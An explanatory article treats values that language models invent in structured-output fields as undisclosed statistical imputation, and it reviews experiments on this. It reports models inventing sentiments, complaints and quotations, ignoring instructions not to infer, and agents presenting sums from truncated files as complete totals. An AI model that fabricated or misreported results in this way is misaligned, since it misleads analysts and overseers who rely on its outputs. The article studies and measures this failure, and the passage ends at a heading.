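# Model-fabricated values as undisclosed imputation, and their statistical consequences

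## What does it mean to call a fabricated value an undisclosed imputation?

Imputation is the statistical practice of filling a gap in a dataset with an estimated or randomly drawn value, so that analysts can work with the dataset as if it were complete. Statistical agencies have done this for decades because people skip survey questions. Statisticians have studied how it affects analyses and concluded that whoever fills a gap should mark the filled-in value, and that analysts should allow for the fact that nobody observed it.

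Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now fill gaps too, often without being asked. This happens when a model processes a document and has to return structured output, which means fixed fields instead of prose, such as a table row, a database record, or a file in JSON (a text format that programs use to exchange data). Sometimes the document doesn't contain the value for a field, and the model supplies one anyway. A fabricated value is one that nothing in the source supports. The term implies no intent to deceive.

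The five customer-support tickets below are fictional, but ticket 2 follows a test case that Usman (2026) gave to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *PhantomFill*. In that ticket, a customer phoned and nobody transcribed the call, but the form still has a required field for the customer's mood.

| Ticket | Priority | Earlier contacts | Call transcribed? | Sentiment in the source | Sentiment in the database | R |
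|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 0 | yes | satisfied | satisfied | 1 |
| 2 | high | 3 | no | (empty) | frustrated | 0 |
| 3 | high | 1 | yes | frustrated | frustrated | 1 |
| 4 | low | 0 | no | (empty) | neutral | 0 |
| 5 | normal | 2 | yes | neutral | neutral | 1 |

An analyst who opens the database sees the stored sentiment but not the columns on either side of it. According to the stored column, two of the five customers were frustrated. The source shows only that one of the three customers with transcribed calls was frustrated, and it contains no evidence about the other two.

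"Frustrated" is a plausible value for ticket 2, given the high priority and three earlier contacts, and a human clerk might well have guessed the same. A statistician would call this imputation, which means predicting a missing entry from the entries that are present. The problem is that the guess on ticket 2 looks exactly like the entry on ticket 3, which was based on a transcript.

### What R records

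Some notation makes this exact. Let Y be the true value of a field in one record, and X the record's other fields. Let R = 1 if somebody observed Y, and R = 0 if nobody did. Let F be the value that the model puts into the empty field. The database then holds

Y* = Y when R = 1, and Y* = F when R = 0,

or, in one line, Y* = R·Y + (1 − R)·F. The fabricated share, p, is the fraction of the column's values that are fabricated. If the model fills every gap, p is simply the share of records with R = 0, which for the five tickets is 0.4. If it leaves some gaps empty, p is smaller.

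An imputation is undisclosed when the dataset keeps Y* without R. Datasets usually disclose R with an imputation flag, a companion field that records whether a value was observed or filled in, and preferably by what method. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Census of Population and Housing* (2016), for example, has flags for items such as age, so users can count the imputed records in any population they study.

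R is easy to lose by accident. Chen, in *Lecture 13*, describes two ways to represent a missing value, which are to put a special symbol such as NA in the cell itself or to keep a separate response indicator. A database that relies on empty cells uses the first way, so the blank is its only record of R. Writing "frustrated" into the cell erases that record, and it can be recovered only by going back to the call log. Galati (2018), in *What does it mean for data to be 'observed' or 'missing'?*, explains that in the formal theory, missingness is a relation between a dataset Y and a response pattern R. Without R, "missing" has no formal meaning, and no statistical method can be used to determine which values are missing.

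### Why the values are missing

The harm done by filling in a missing value depends partly on why the value is missing. Statisticians call the process that creates the gaps the missingness mechanism, and they sort mechanisms into three classes that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. The formal definitions here follow *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (Keogh and Bartlett, 2019). The weighing-scale examples come from *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook.

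Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of observing a value does not depend on the data: Pr(R = 1 | X, Y) = Pr(R = 1). This could happen when a weighing scale runs out of batteries or, for the tickets, when the transcription server crashes for an hour and the calls that happen to come in during that time are lost.

Values are missing at random (MAR) if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the dataset contains: Pr(R = 1 | X, Y) = Pr(R = 1 | X). For example, a scale might fail more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, with the surface recorded each time. Or the company might transcribe most high-priority calls and few low-priority ones, choosing haphazardly within each group. The name often misleads people at first, because the missing transcripts aren't spread evenly across all calls and are random only among calls of the same priority.

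Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the observed variables X. This happens, for example, when a scale fails more often under heavy objects, or when the angriest callers refuse to let a company record them.

The missingness mechanism determines which tickets contain the model's fills. After the server crash, the fills are spread across all kinds of tickets. Under the company's transcription policy, they are concentrated among the low-priority ones. In the last case, they are on the tickets where customers were angriest, and the priority and contact history may give the model no indication of this. An analyst needs R to tabulate missingness against priority and notice that the gaps aren't completely random. Even with R, telling MAR from MNAR is harder, because the values that would settle it are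 the missing ones.

### One fill or several

The idea of adjusting an analysis for filled-in values is about as old as the practice of filling them in. *Historic overview*, another section of van Buuren's textbook, traces the first statistical method for replacing a missing value to Allan and Wishart in 1930. They gave formulae for estimating a single missing observation, and advised putting the estimate into the data and deducting one degree of freedom so that the analysis did not count the estimate as extra evidence. The word "imputation" came later, in a 1957 publication of the U.S. Census Bureau.

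Putting one value into each gap is single imputation. In 1977, Fritz Scheuren was working with the Census Bureau on survey data with missing incomes. The Bureau filled each gap with the answer of a similar respondent, a single-imputation method called the hot deck. Scheuren saw that the variance of the results could not be calculated properly, and asked Rubin what to do. Rubin proposed multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different draws to produce several complete versions of the dataset. The analyst runs the same analysis on every version and combines the results using formulae now known as Rubin's rules. The more the results vary between versions, the more they depend on how the gaps were filled.

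A dataset can flag its imputed values without providing several imputations for each one. With only one flagged value for each missing entry, users can tell that the value is a guess but not how good a guess it is.

An imputation made with a language model can still be disclosed. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) deleted half of the answers to survey questions, then used language models and ordinary statistical methods to fill them in. They imputed more than five million answers across four surveys. They compared the results with the deleted answers and checked the coverage of the confidence intervals. This was imputation in the ordinary sense, because they also knew which cells had been filled in, which is the information R records.

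### The model as an implicit imputer

The closest theoretical treatment of unrequested imputation is van Buuren's *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026). It considers a model that must answer a question when part of the relevant text is missing. The answer depends on what the missing text would have said, so producing an answer amounts to filling in that text. The imputation is implicit because the filled-in text need not appear anywhere. Van Buuren maps this process onto multiple imputation term by term. The first two columns below paraphrase that correspondence, and the third applies it to ticket 2.

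| Multiple imputation | Repeated sampling from a language model | Ticket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity of interest | The correct answer to the question | The caller's mood |
| Observed and missing predictors | The text supplied and the text withheld | The ticket's metadata; the words of the call |
| Imputation model: missing predictors given observed ones | Implicit in the model's weights | What training data associate with a high priority and three earlier contacts |
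| Analysis model: the result given all predictors | The answer given the supplied and implied text | A mood label for the implied call |
| One estimate per completed dataset | One answer per sample | "Frustrated" |
| Variance between the estimates | Entropy of the sampled answers | Unknown after a single run |
| Variance within each completed dataset | Token log-probability (not used) | Not stored |
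| Total variance | Not estimated | None |

Statisticians impute missing values and analyze the data in separate steps, often done by different people. A language model completes the missing context and returns the answer in a single pass, without producing a version of the missing text that anyone could inspect.

The entropy row is there because sentiment labels aren't numbers and so have no variance. Van Buuren uses Shannon entropy instead: H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples that gave answer k. Suppose ten runs on ticket 2 gave "frustrated" six times, "neutral" three times and "satisfied" once. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.90, not far below the maximum of 1.10 for three labels. If all ten runs gave "frustrated", H would be zero. Van Buuren's criterion is that this spread should grow as information goes missing. An experiment with truncated reading passages tests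 this. A proper imputer passes its uncertainty on to later steps. A database with one value per cell suppresses that uncertainty, however varied the ten answers were, which makes the imputation improper.

The correspondence needs to shift by one level to fit a database. In van Buuren's main setting, a person reads the answer as the end product, whereas in the ticket table the answer is an entry in a column, and the quantity of interest is something like the share of frustrated customers over thousands of rows. Someone who never saw the model run therefore does a second analysis after the fused one. One of van Buuren's suggestions comes close to this case. A model scores a child's development several times from an incomplete caregiver report, and the repeated scores serve as multiple imputations of the true score. That would be a respectable procedure, but running the model once and storing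 only the score would make it an undisclosed imputation.

### How the fill differs from a statistician's

*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) defines imputation as replacing missing entries with estimated values "according to a predefined strategy". A fabricated value follows no predefined strategy, and most of the differences between fabrication and ordinary imputation result from this.

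*Applications of multiple imputation in medical studies*, by Barnard and Meng, describes multiple imputation as building a model to approximate the true relationship between the unobserved data and the available information. The statistician usually fits this model to the dataset at hand. The hot deck likewise takes its fills from respondents to the same survey. A language model's fill for ticket 2 draws on whatever its training text contained about annoyed customers, who may or may not resemble this company's customers. *Some dangers, some do's and some don'ts*, also from van Buuren's textbook, notes that an imputer with information the analyst lacks can make the final results more precise. The same section warns that an "uncongenial" imputation model, one that is more restrictive than the later analysis or leaves out important causes of the missingness, brings bias. An analyst can check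 a published imputation model for such a mismatch, but nobody can write down the model behind the language model's fill.

Statistics Canada's *Imputation* guidelines define an imputation model as a set of assumptions about the variables that need filling, and call for a serious modelling effort in choosing it. The economist Charles Manski argues that every imputation method makes assumptions, explicit or not, about the distribution of the missing data, and that the results depend critically on them. The Census Bureau says that its hot deck matches people on characteristics such as age, race and sex, so a critic can argue that those are the wrong ones. The fabricated value "frustrated" comes with no statement of the assumptions behind it, so a critic can't dispute them in the same way.

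An ordinary extraction pipeline runs the model once per document, so it records a single value even if the model's answers would vary between runs. Repeating the run would not make it multiple imputation in Rubin's strict sense, which also requires drawing the imputation model's parameters afresh each time. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that language models don't do this, so the spread of their answers can understate the real uncertainty. The worst difference from disclosed imputation is that fabricated values aren't flagged as imputed, which hides all the other differences.

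Statisticians' openly disclosed imputations can also be poorly justified. *Inference with Imputed Data: The Allure of Making Stuff Up* (Manski, 2022) criticizes even carefully documented imputation, because there is rarely good reason to believe the assumed distribution of the missing values. One of its examples is the U.S. family poverty rate for 2001. Of the 89,063 families interviewed, 43.6% had missing income data. Hot-deck imputation gave an estimate of 14.6%. With no assumption about the missing incomes, the data were compatible with any rate from 11.0% to 31.5%.

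But Manski needed to know how many families had missing data to do that calculation. The same arithmetic works on the tickets. If neither untranscribed caller was frustrated, the share is one in five; if both were, it is three in five. Anyone with R can work that out, and can discard the model's fills if they don't trust them. Someone with only the stored column gets 40% and has no reason to doubt it. Disclosure therefore lets the user reject a fill, though it doesn't make the fill correct.

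This matters more when different people fill in and analyse the data. Multiple imputation was originally conceived for a data disseminator who completed the datasets and separate users who analysed them, as the review *Multiple Imputation* (2018) recounts, so users depended on values someone else had filled in. Xie and Meng write in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective* that "Real-life data are almost never really real," since they have usually been through some cleaning before an investigator sees them. With fabricated values, even the person who set up the pipeline may not know that anything was filled in.

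### Where the analogy strains

Imputation presupposes that a value exists but is missing. The DDI Alliance's *XML Schema Tag Library*, a standard for describing survey data, quotes a definition of imputation as estimating "missing values for items that a survey respondent failed to provide". The caller on ticket 2 was in some mood, so the missing sentiment fits the definition.

An invented quotation is hard to treat as an imputation. Usman's form also asked for a "representative quote" from the untranscribed call. The customer presumably said something, but a representative quote exists only once someone has picked a sentence from a transcript. Nobody did that here, so there is no true Y for the model to have missed. It also makes little sense to average over several invented quotations, as one might over several plausible moods. An invented quotation is a false statement about what a person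 said. Usman writes in the abstract that GPT-5.5 quoted customers "it never heard", but in the field-by-field results it invented the sentiment on all 20 untranscribed tickets and the quotation on none of them, writing "no quote available" or the like instead. Smaller open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) did invent quotations in a companion test, on social-media posts that came without the text of any replies.

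A cell can also be empty because the field doesn't apply. A customer who never cancelled has no cancellation date, so the empty cell is correct. If a model writes a date there, it hasn't estimated anything, because no true date exists. R can't represent this case, since R = 0 means that a value exists but wasn't observed. The notation works only for records where the field applies, and a dataset needs a separate code for the rest.

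Whole records can be fabricated too. *Padding to k* (2026) reports that open-weight models pad their extraction lists when the form sets a minimum count. If a form requires at least five complaints and a letter contains three, a model that pads the list will invent two. These invented records differ from those imputed for "unit nonresponse", the survey term for a missing record. Statistics Canada notes that statisticians occasionally impute for unit nonresponse, but they do so for a real unit, such as a household on the sampling list that never answered the door. The two invented complaints correspond to nothing in the world, and they inflate the number of records, so even a simple count of complaints is wrong. A list of which records are genuine would help more here than a flag on each value.

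The last case that fits the term "imputation" poorly is a true value that the model changed, such as a call length of 14 minutes in the source and 41 in the database. R = 1 because the source contained the value, but Y* differs from Y. Statisticians call this measurement error. Official usage blurs the line between measurement error and imputation a little. Statistics Canada's definition of imputation covers "invalid or inconsistent" values as well as missing ones. *GSBPM version v5.2*, the process model that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes for statistical offices, also has an "edit and impute" step that replaces incorrect data and flags the new values as changed. In both, however, the old value is first identified as faulty, which doesn't happen when a model turns 14 into 41.

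Keogh and Bartlett treat a badly measured variable as a partly missing one, and describe a continuum. When the error is small, the recorded value still carries a lot of information about the true value, and it carries less as the error grows. A fabricated value is at the far end of this continuum, where the recorded value adds no information about Y beyond what the rest of the source already provides. This matters in practice because a mismeasured value such as 41 may still be useful to an analyst (most long calls will still be recorded as long), while a call length invented from the priority field only repeats the information in that field.

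The link also makes a set of tools available. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) takes electronic health records that contain errors, has a subset of them validated, and treats the true values in all the other records as missing. Its R marks whether a record was validated, not whether the source contained the value, so here V = 1 denotes a record that someone has checked against its source. Researchers choose which records to check, so they know the missingness mechanism for V, whereas they have to assume the one for R. If they choose by simple random sampling, the mechanism is MCAR by design.

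## Why does a required field lead a model to invent a value?

On ticket 2, the form required a sentiment, but the source had none. A model may fill in such a field anyway for two reasons. The software that runs the model can block every reply except a completed form. Training can also incline a model to complete the form even when other replies are allowed. These two causes are easy to confuse, and the main experiment on the subject mostly measures the effect of training.

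### How software forces a reply into a form

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the software may pick. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's guide for developers, describes a commercial version. On ticket 2 it would work like this:

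1. The developer writes a schema, which lists the form's fields, their types and which of them are required. Sentiment is a closed list (an "enum") of three labels.
2. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what can follow what.
3. The model starts the form. Because sentiment is required, the grammar has no route to the closing bracket that skips it.
4. After the field's name, the grammar permits only tokens that begin one of the three labels. The software masks all other tokens, which means it sets their probability to zero.
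5. The software picks from what is left, and the model moves on to the next field.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the masking step as a formula. If M is the set of permitted tokens and P(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

P′(v) = P(v)/Z for v in M, and 0 otherwise, where Z is the sum of P(v) over M.

The numbers below are made up, and they treat each answer as a single token.

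| Next words | Before masking | Three labels permitted | Labels plus an escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown", "no transcript" and the like | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| "insufficient_evidence" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "frustrated" | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "neutral" | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "satisfied" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Before masking, this model puts 90% of its probability on answers equivalent to "unknown". The mask permits only the three labels, so Z is 0.10, each label's probability rises tenfold, and "frustrated" becomes the most likely answer. The database stores the word but not Z. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would give "frustrated", "neutral" and "satisfied" in a ratio of about 6:3:1, as would a model that was moderately confident about the caller's mood.

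*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls Z the feasible mass and shows that it determines how much masking distorts the model's answer. The usual measure of this distortion, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals −log Z because masking multiplies every surviving probability by 1/Z. The divergence is zero when the mask removes nothing and 2.3 when Z is 0.10.

The last column of the table adds an escape value, a permitted entry that lets the model leave the question unanswered. "Frustrated" still wins. Masking works on strings, so the probability on "unknown" doesn't move to "insufficient_evidence" just because they mean the same thing. Real systems soften this, since the model usually sees the schema before it answers and can shift towards the permitted wording. (Anthropic automatically adds a prompt explaining the format.)

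None of this checks whether a value is true. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that JSON that conforms to a schema may still be factually false.

### Whether the schema has room for "not stated"

In OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Structured outputs*, developers must mark every field as required, but they can allow null (JSON's empty value) as an alternative to a field's normal type. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. It advises developers to say in the prompt what the model should return in that case.

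Anthropic limits a single request to 24 optional fields and 16 fields that permit more than one type, such as nullable fields, because these fields make the grammar take more computation to compile. A form with 40 nullable fields therefore exceeds the limit. Fields with a closed list of values can avoid this limit by including "not_stated" as one of the values.

Anthropic recommends making fields required where possible when a schema is too complex. It also suggests having Claude write the default value for a field that always has a reasonable one. This is harmless for a unit of temperature, but filling in a default for a customer's mood would be single imputation, and the value would need a flag.

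Both companies let a model break the schema to refuse on safety grounds, and both mark such refusals so that a program can detect them, but a missing transcript isn't a safety matter. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice form from empty input, despite an instruction to leave the defaults alone. The developer couldn't reproduce this through the API, so it's weak evidence. One reply usefully suggests offering the model two alternative forms, one for the invoice and one for "insufficient_info".

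### Why training favours a completed form

Usman argues that developers train format compliance as a hard constraint and abstention as a soft preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. This is a hypothesis, since Usman did not observe the training. It is plausible, partly because a program can detect a broken form instantly, whereas detecting an invented value requires reading the source.

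Scoring can also reward guessing. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) cites the argument that optimising for ordinary accuracy encourages models to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with probability q of being right earns q − c(1 − q) on average, so guessing pays whenever

q > c/(1 + c).

Ordinary accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers (c = 0), so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure, so it should abstain if it is only 60% sure that the caller was frustrated.

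### The PhantomFill experiment

In July 2026, Usman tested 13 models by changing the answer format while keeping the input and question fixed. The main inputs were 40 social-media posts that showed their like and reply counts but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe the public reaction in one of three formats. The first was a few sentences of prose. The second was a JSON form in which every field accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third was a JSON form with no escape value, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a list with a minimum number of entries, and a representative quote.

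Any concrete claim about the reaction counted as a fabrication, because the input contained no evidence of a reaction. Code scored the JSON forms, and a language model judged the prose. A second judge agreed with the language model 93% of the time (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61).

The table gives the percentage of answers with fabrications. Each cell covers 40 trials, except that Opus had 53 for each JSON form. The models that fabricated least in prose come first.

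| Model | Open weights? | Prose | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma4 e4B | yes | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | yes | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma4 26B | yes | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | yes | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 95 | 100 | 100 |
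| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | yes | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in prose but always did when the fields were required. The comparison between its two JSON forms is more informative because code scored both. The rate was 0% (95% interval 0 to 9) when the form allowed "insufficient evidence" and 100% (91 to 100) when the fields were required. The difference came from whether the form allowed that answer, not from JSON itself, though the required form also had a minimum list length.

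Masking can't explain this result, because Usman reached GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their makers' command-line tools and asked for JSON in the prompt. GPT-5.5 could have replied that it had no data, as Haiku did in all 40 trials with the required form. Its 100% rate therefore comes from a learned habit of completing forms.

The abstract's claim that "the form itself causes hallucination" is an overstatement for most of the open-weight models. They made up a reaction in 65 to 100% of prose answers, 91% on average, so required fields added only about nine percentage points. The main exception is Gemma4 e4B, whose rate rose from 65% in prose to 92% with the escape value and 100% without it.

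Gemma4 26B fabricated values in 88% of prose answers, but in 60% of forms with an escape value. Most of the forms still contained a fabricated value, but 16 of the 40 did not, which contradicts Usman's further claim that all nine open-weight models "ignore" the escape value.

Usman concluded from the Claude results that resistance comes from training rather than scale, because Haiku, the smallest of the three models, and Opus, the largest, mostly refused the required form while Sonnet filled it in. The results fit that conclusion, but Usman inferred it from three models whose training he couldn't inspect. Haiku's results are also odd, because it fabricated in more than half of its answers in both formats that allowed an honest reply, but never in the format that didn't allow one.

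#### With the grammar enforced

Usman then ran five of the open-weight models on the same posts under real constrained decoding. They fabricated values in 98 to 100% of trials without an escape value and in all 200 trials with one. No model used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, used it 12 times in total for how controversial the post was.

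Usman thinks the models notice the escape value but don't use it where it would mean giving no answer. A simpler possible explanation is that a model fills in a form in order, and each value becomes part of the text it continues from. In the typical output Usman describes, the model has already written "positive", three themes and an invented reaction before it reaches the controversy field, so by then the form looks as if its author had read the replies.

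These five models had fabricated in 82 to 100% of their prose answers, so enforcement could not have raised their rates much. Usman didn't test the effect of enforcement on a model that tends not to fabricate in prose, such as Opus, which would have been more informative.

#### Which fields, and which subject

GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern on the 20 untranscribed support tickets. It fabricated nothing when it answered in prose or had an escape value, but with required fields it invented a sentiment for all 20 tickets, complaints for 3, and a quotation for none. Usman's explanation is that a text field has room for a disclaimer, while a closed list of options doesn't.

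This explanation is convincing for closed lists. Usman extends it to lists with a minimum length, but 3 out of 20 is weak support. The explanation also seems to fit GPT-5.5 better than small models, which invented reactions in text fields even when the grammar allowed null.

The three Claude models invented nothing on the tickets in any format. Sonnet had made up a crowd's mood in 90% of the required forms, but it refused to fill in the ticket form all 20 times. Usman suggests that training may discourage inventing one person's words more than summarising a crowd, or that asking for a verbatim quote made the fabrication unusually obvious. When the tickets included transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing out of general caution. A model's fabrication rate on one form may be a poor guide to its rate on another.

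#### Adding an instruction

Prompt instructions did not reliably stop models from fabricating values for required fields. Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. When models answered in prose, it cut fabrication from 39% to 4%, although those figures come from an earlier version of the task. With required fields, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models kept fabricating despite the instruction. Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without it. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field.

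With only 10 trials per model, ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true fabrication rate as low as 72%, so the instruction could have helped a little without anyone noticing. The schema didn't allow Phi-4's nulls, and an enforced grammar would have blocked them.

### Escape values in other tests

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tests masking itself more cleanly. Three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) had to choose one of ten software tools for a user's request, or "None" if no tool fitted. Each model did the task in English and Korean. Lee kept the prompt identical and compared free generation with output constrained to the ten names and "None".

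When the correct answer was "None", the constraint lowered accuracy in four of the six combinations, by up to 29.5 points, and did not clearly raise it in the other two. When the request needed a tool, accuracy rose in all six. The constraint made the models more likely to name a tool, even though "None" was always an option.

Lee also ran a condition that had no grammar but stopped the answer after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score by 20 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5, mostly by making unreadable answers readable. So part of the apparent effect of a grammar can come from the lack of room to explain. In an exploratory analysis, the mask did no visible harm when it removed less than roughly half of the probability, but the harm rose steeply above that. Choosing a tool differs from filling a database cell, but both can use the same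 structure, a closed list with one escape value.

De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, found that models used escape values much better. They gave seven models transcripts of people reading neutral sentences aloud with one hand in cold or warm water, and asked the models to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10. A simple classifier trained on the words did no better than chance, so the transcripts had no usable information about pain. The JSON form accepted null for the score and had a separate field for abstaining. Six models abstained on 99 to 100% of these transcripts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 91%.

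Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Sonnet 4.6, which fabricated values in 100% and 90%, respectively, of Usman's forms with an escape value. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. De and Pavuluri told the models to use only the transcript, and in one of their three ordinary prompts they said that abstaining was fully acceptable. A model also has nothing to guess from in a sentence about a birch canoe, whereas it could infer approval from 12,400 likes.

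Pressure in the prompt could stop models from abstaining. When the prompt said that a physician needed a number and that abstaining wasn't an option, one model's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100% depending on the wording. Most models that gave a score anyway reported low confidence, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave confident scores in 53% and 76% of cases, respectively, compared with at most 15% for the others. Adding an escape value is easy and often works, but a developer has to check that the chosen model uses it on the form in question.

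### What it costs to refuse by breaking the form

The drawback of Haiku's 0% and Opus's 13% on the required form is that Haiku replied in prose in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53, and a program that expects JSON treats such a reply as a crash. Usman calls this the refusal tax. On the tickets, Opus refused in a better way, by returning JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The program would still reject it as the wrong form, but a developer could write a rule to recognise it.

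For the dataset, a crash is better than a fabricated value, because the gap stays visible and R is still 0. But if the program retries until it gets a valid form, even a fairly honest model becomes a source of undisclosed imputations. The required form accepts only a concrete sentiment, so on a post with no replies every valid form contains a fabrication. If each attempt fabricates with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of storing a fabricated value within k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. For Opus, f was 7/53, so five attempts would bring the chance to about one half.

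### From test rates to real documents

Usman's rates estimate f, the chance that a model fills a field when the source has no value for it. They don't show how common fabricated values are in practice, because Usman built the inputs so that nobody could answer the question. If m is the share of records with no value in the source, the fabricated share of the column is p = m × f. For example, if a company failed to transcribe 5% of its calls and its model always filled the gap, 5% of the column would be fabricated.

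Estimating f on real documents requires a scoring system that separates invented values from other errors. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It distinguishes between fields that are present with a value, explicitly null, or absent from the output. It counts an omission when the model leaves out a field whose correct answer is a value, and a hallucination when the model supplies a value where the correct answer is null. In a database, such a hallucination is a fabricated value.

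Ferguson and colleagues' published results don't give a separate rate for hallucinations. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 210 attempts to extract data from 35 PDF documents, and 51% of the attempts produced valid JSON. Only 4.6% of all fields were correct, because an invalid file counted as a failure on every field. Within the valid files, 72.9% of fields were correct. Using the providers' constrained-decoding modes lowered validity to 37%, mainly because every provider rejected the schema for résumés as unsupported. They suggest that constrained decoding also prevents a model in difficulty from skipping a field or writing null where the schema doesn't allow it.

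An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, comes from LlamaIndex, which sells one of the systems tested. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms. Their schemas allow null, and a correct null earns credit. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 95.4% on dense documents, so it invented values for at most about 5% of the fields.

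That could still be a large share of the blanks. In the hand-checked forms, 84% of the fields had a marked location on the page, and most of the rest were blank. If dense documents in general are similar, GPT-5.5 could have filled anywhere from none to more than a quarter of the blank fields. This bound is rough, but it allows for far more fabrication than the 0% GPT-5.5 achieved with an escape value in Usman's test.

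*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer models on a harder version of the LlamaIndex benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of 100 documents without error, and GPT-6 Astra extracted 59. The scores don't distinguish misread charts from invented values, so they don't show whether the newer models leave blank fields blank. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of PhantomFill on these models.

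## What do agents record when a file, search or tool fails?

In the PhantomFill experiment, the models could see the whole input, and the input lacked the value. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file reader, a database query or a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. It can lack a value even when the value exists, because the call that should fetch it can fail. What the agent then records depends heavily on how the call fails.

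### A file that stops halfway

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, give an example in which an agent has to add up revenue:

1. The agent calls a tool to read the data.
2. The tool returns half of the rows and no error message.
3. The agent takes these rows for the whole dataset and adds up the revenue.
4. It reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total is 48,750.

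The agent correctly added real rows, but summing only the rows that arrived gives the same total as filling in zero for every missing row. In the earlier notation, ΣR·Y equals ΣY* with F = 0. The agent has in effect imputed zero revenue to half of the rows. If it then writes 32,000 into a quarterly table next to totals from intact files, readers can't tell from the table that this total came from an incomplete file.

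If the operating system refuses to open the file, the tool returns "permission denied" and the agent has nothing to add up. The agent usually reports the problem, but it can also look for another copy or make up a number.

Kaynar and colleagues measured this difference by giving four models 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and breaking one tool call per run in one of nine ways. Every task had another route to the answer. A language model compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it gave no result. The table shows results for five of the nine faults and the average over all 2,100 runs.

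| Fault | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |
| All nine faults | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

The 38.3% for partial data is probably an underestimate. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, for example because the call returned only one row.

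In a second experiment, the researchers broke the same call each time and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned a refusal. Rates also differed by model. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all runs, compared with 19% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B and 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. But DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

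Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried it at most once. This difference doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication, because a truncated file never visibly fails, so runs with truncated files mostly fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. After permission and login errors, the rate was 11 to 15% however often the agent retried. The number of retries probably mainly reflects whether the agent knew that something had failed.

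This would also explain why telling agents to be honest helped with only some faults. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after permission errors, but went from 38% to 40% with partial data. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help agents notice, since fabrication on partial data rose to 52% without it.

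### Failures with and without an error message

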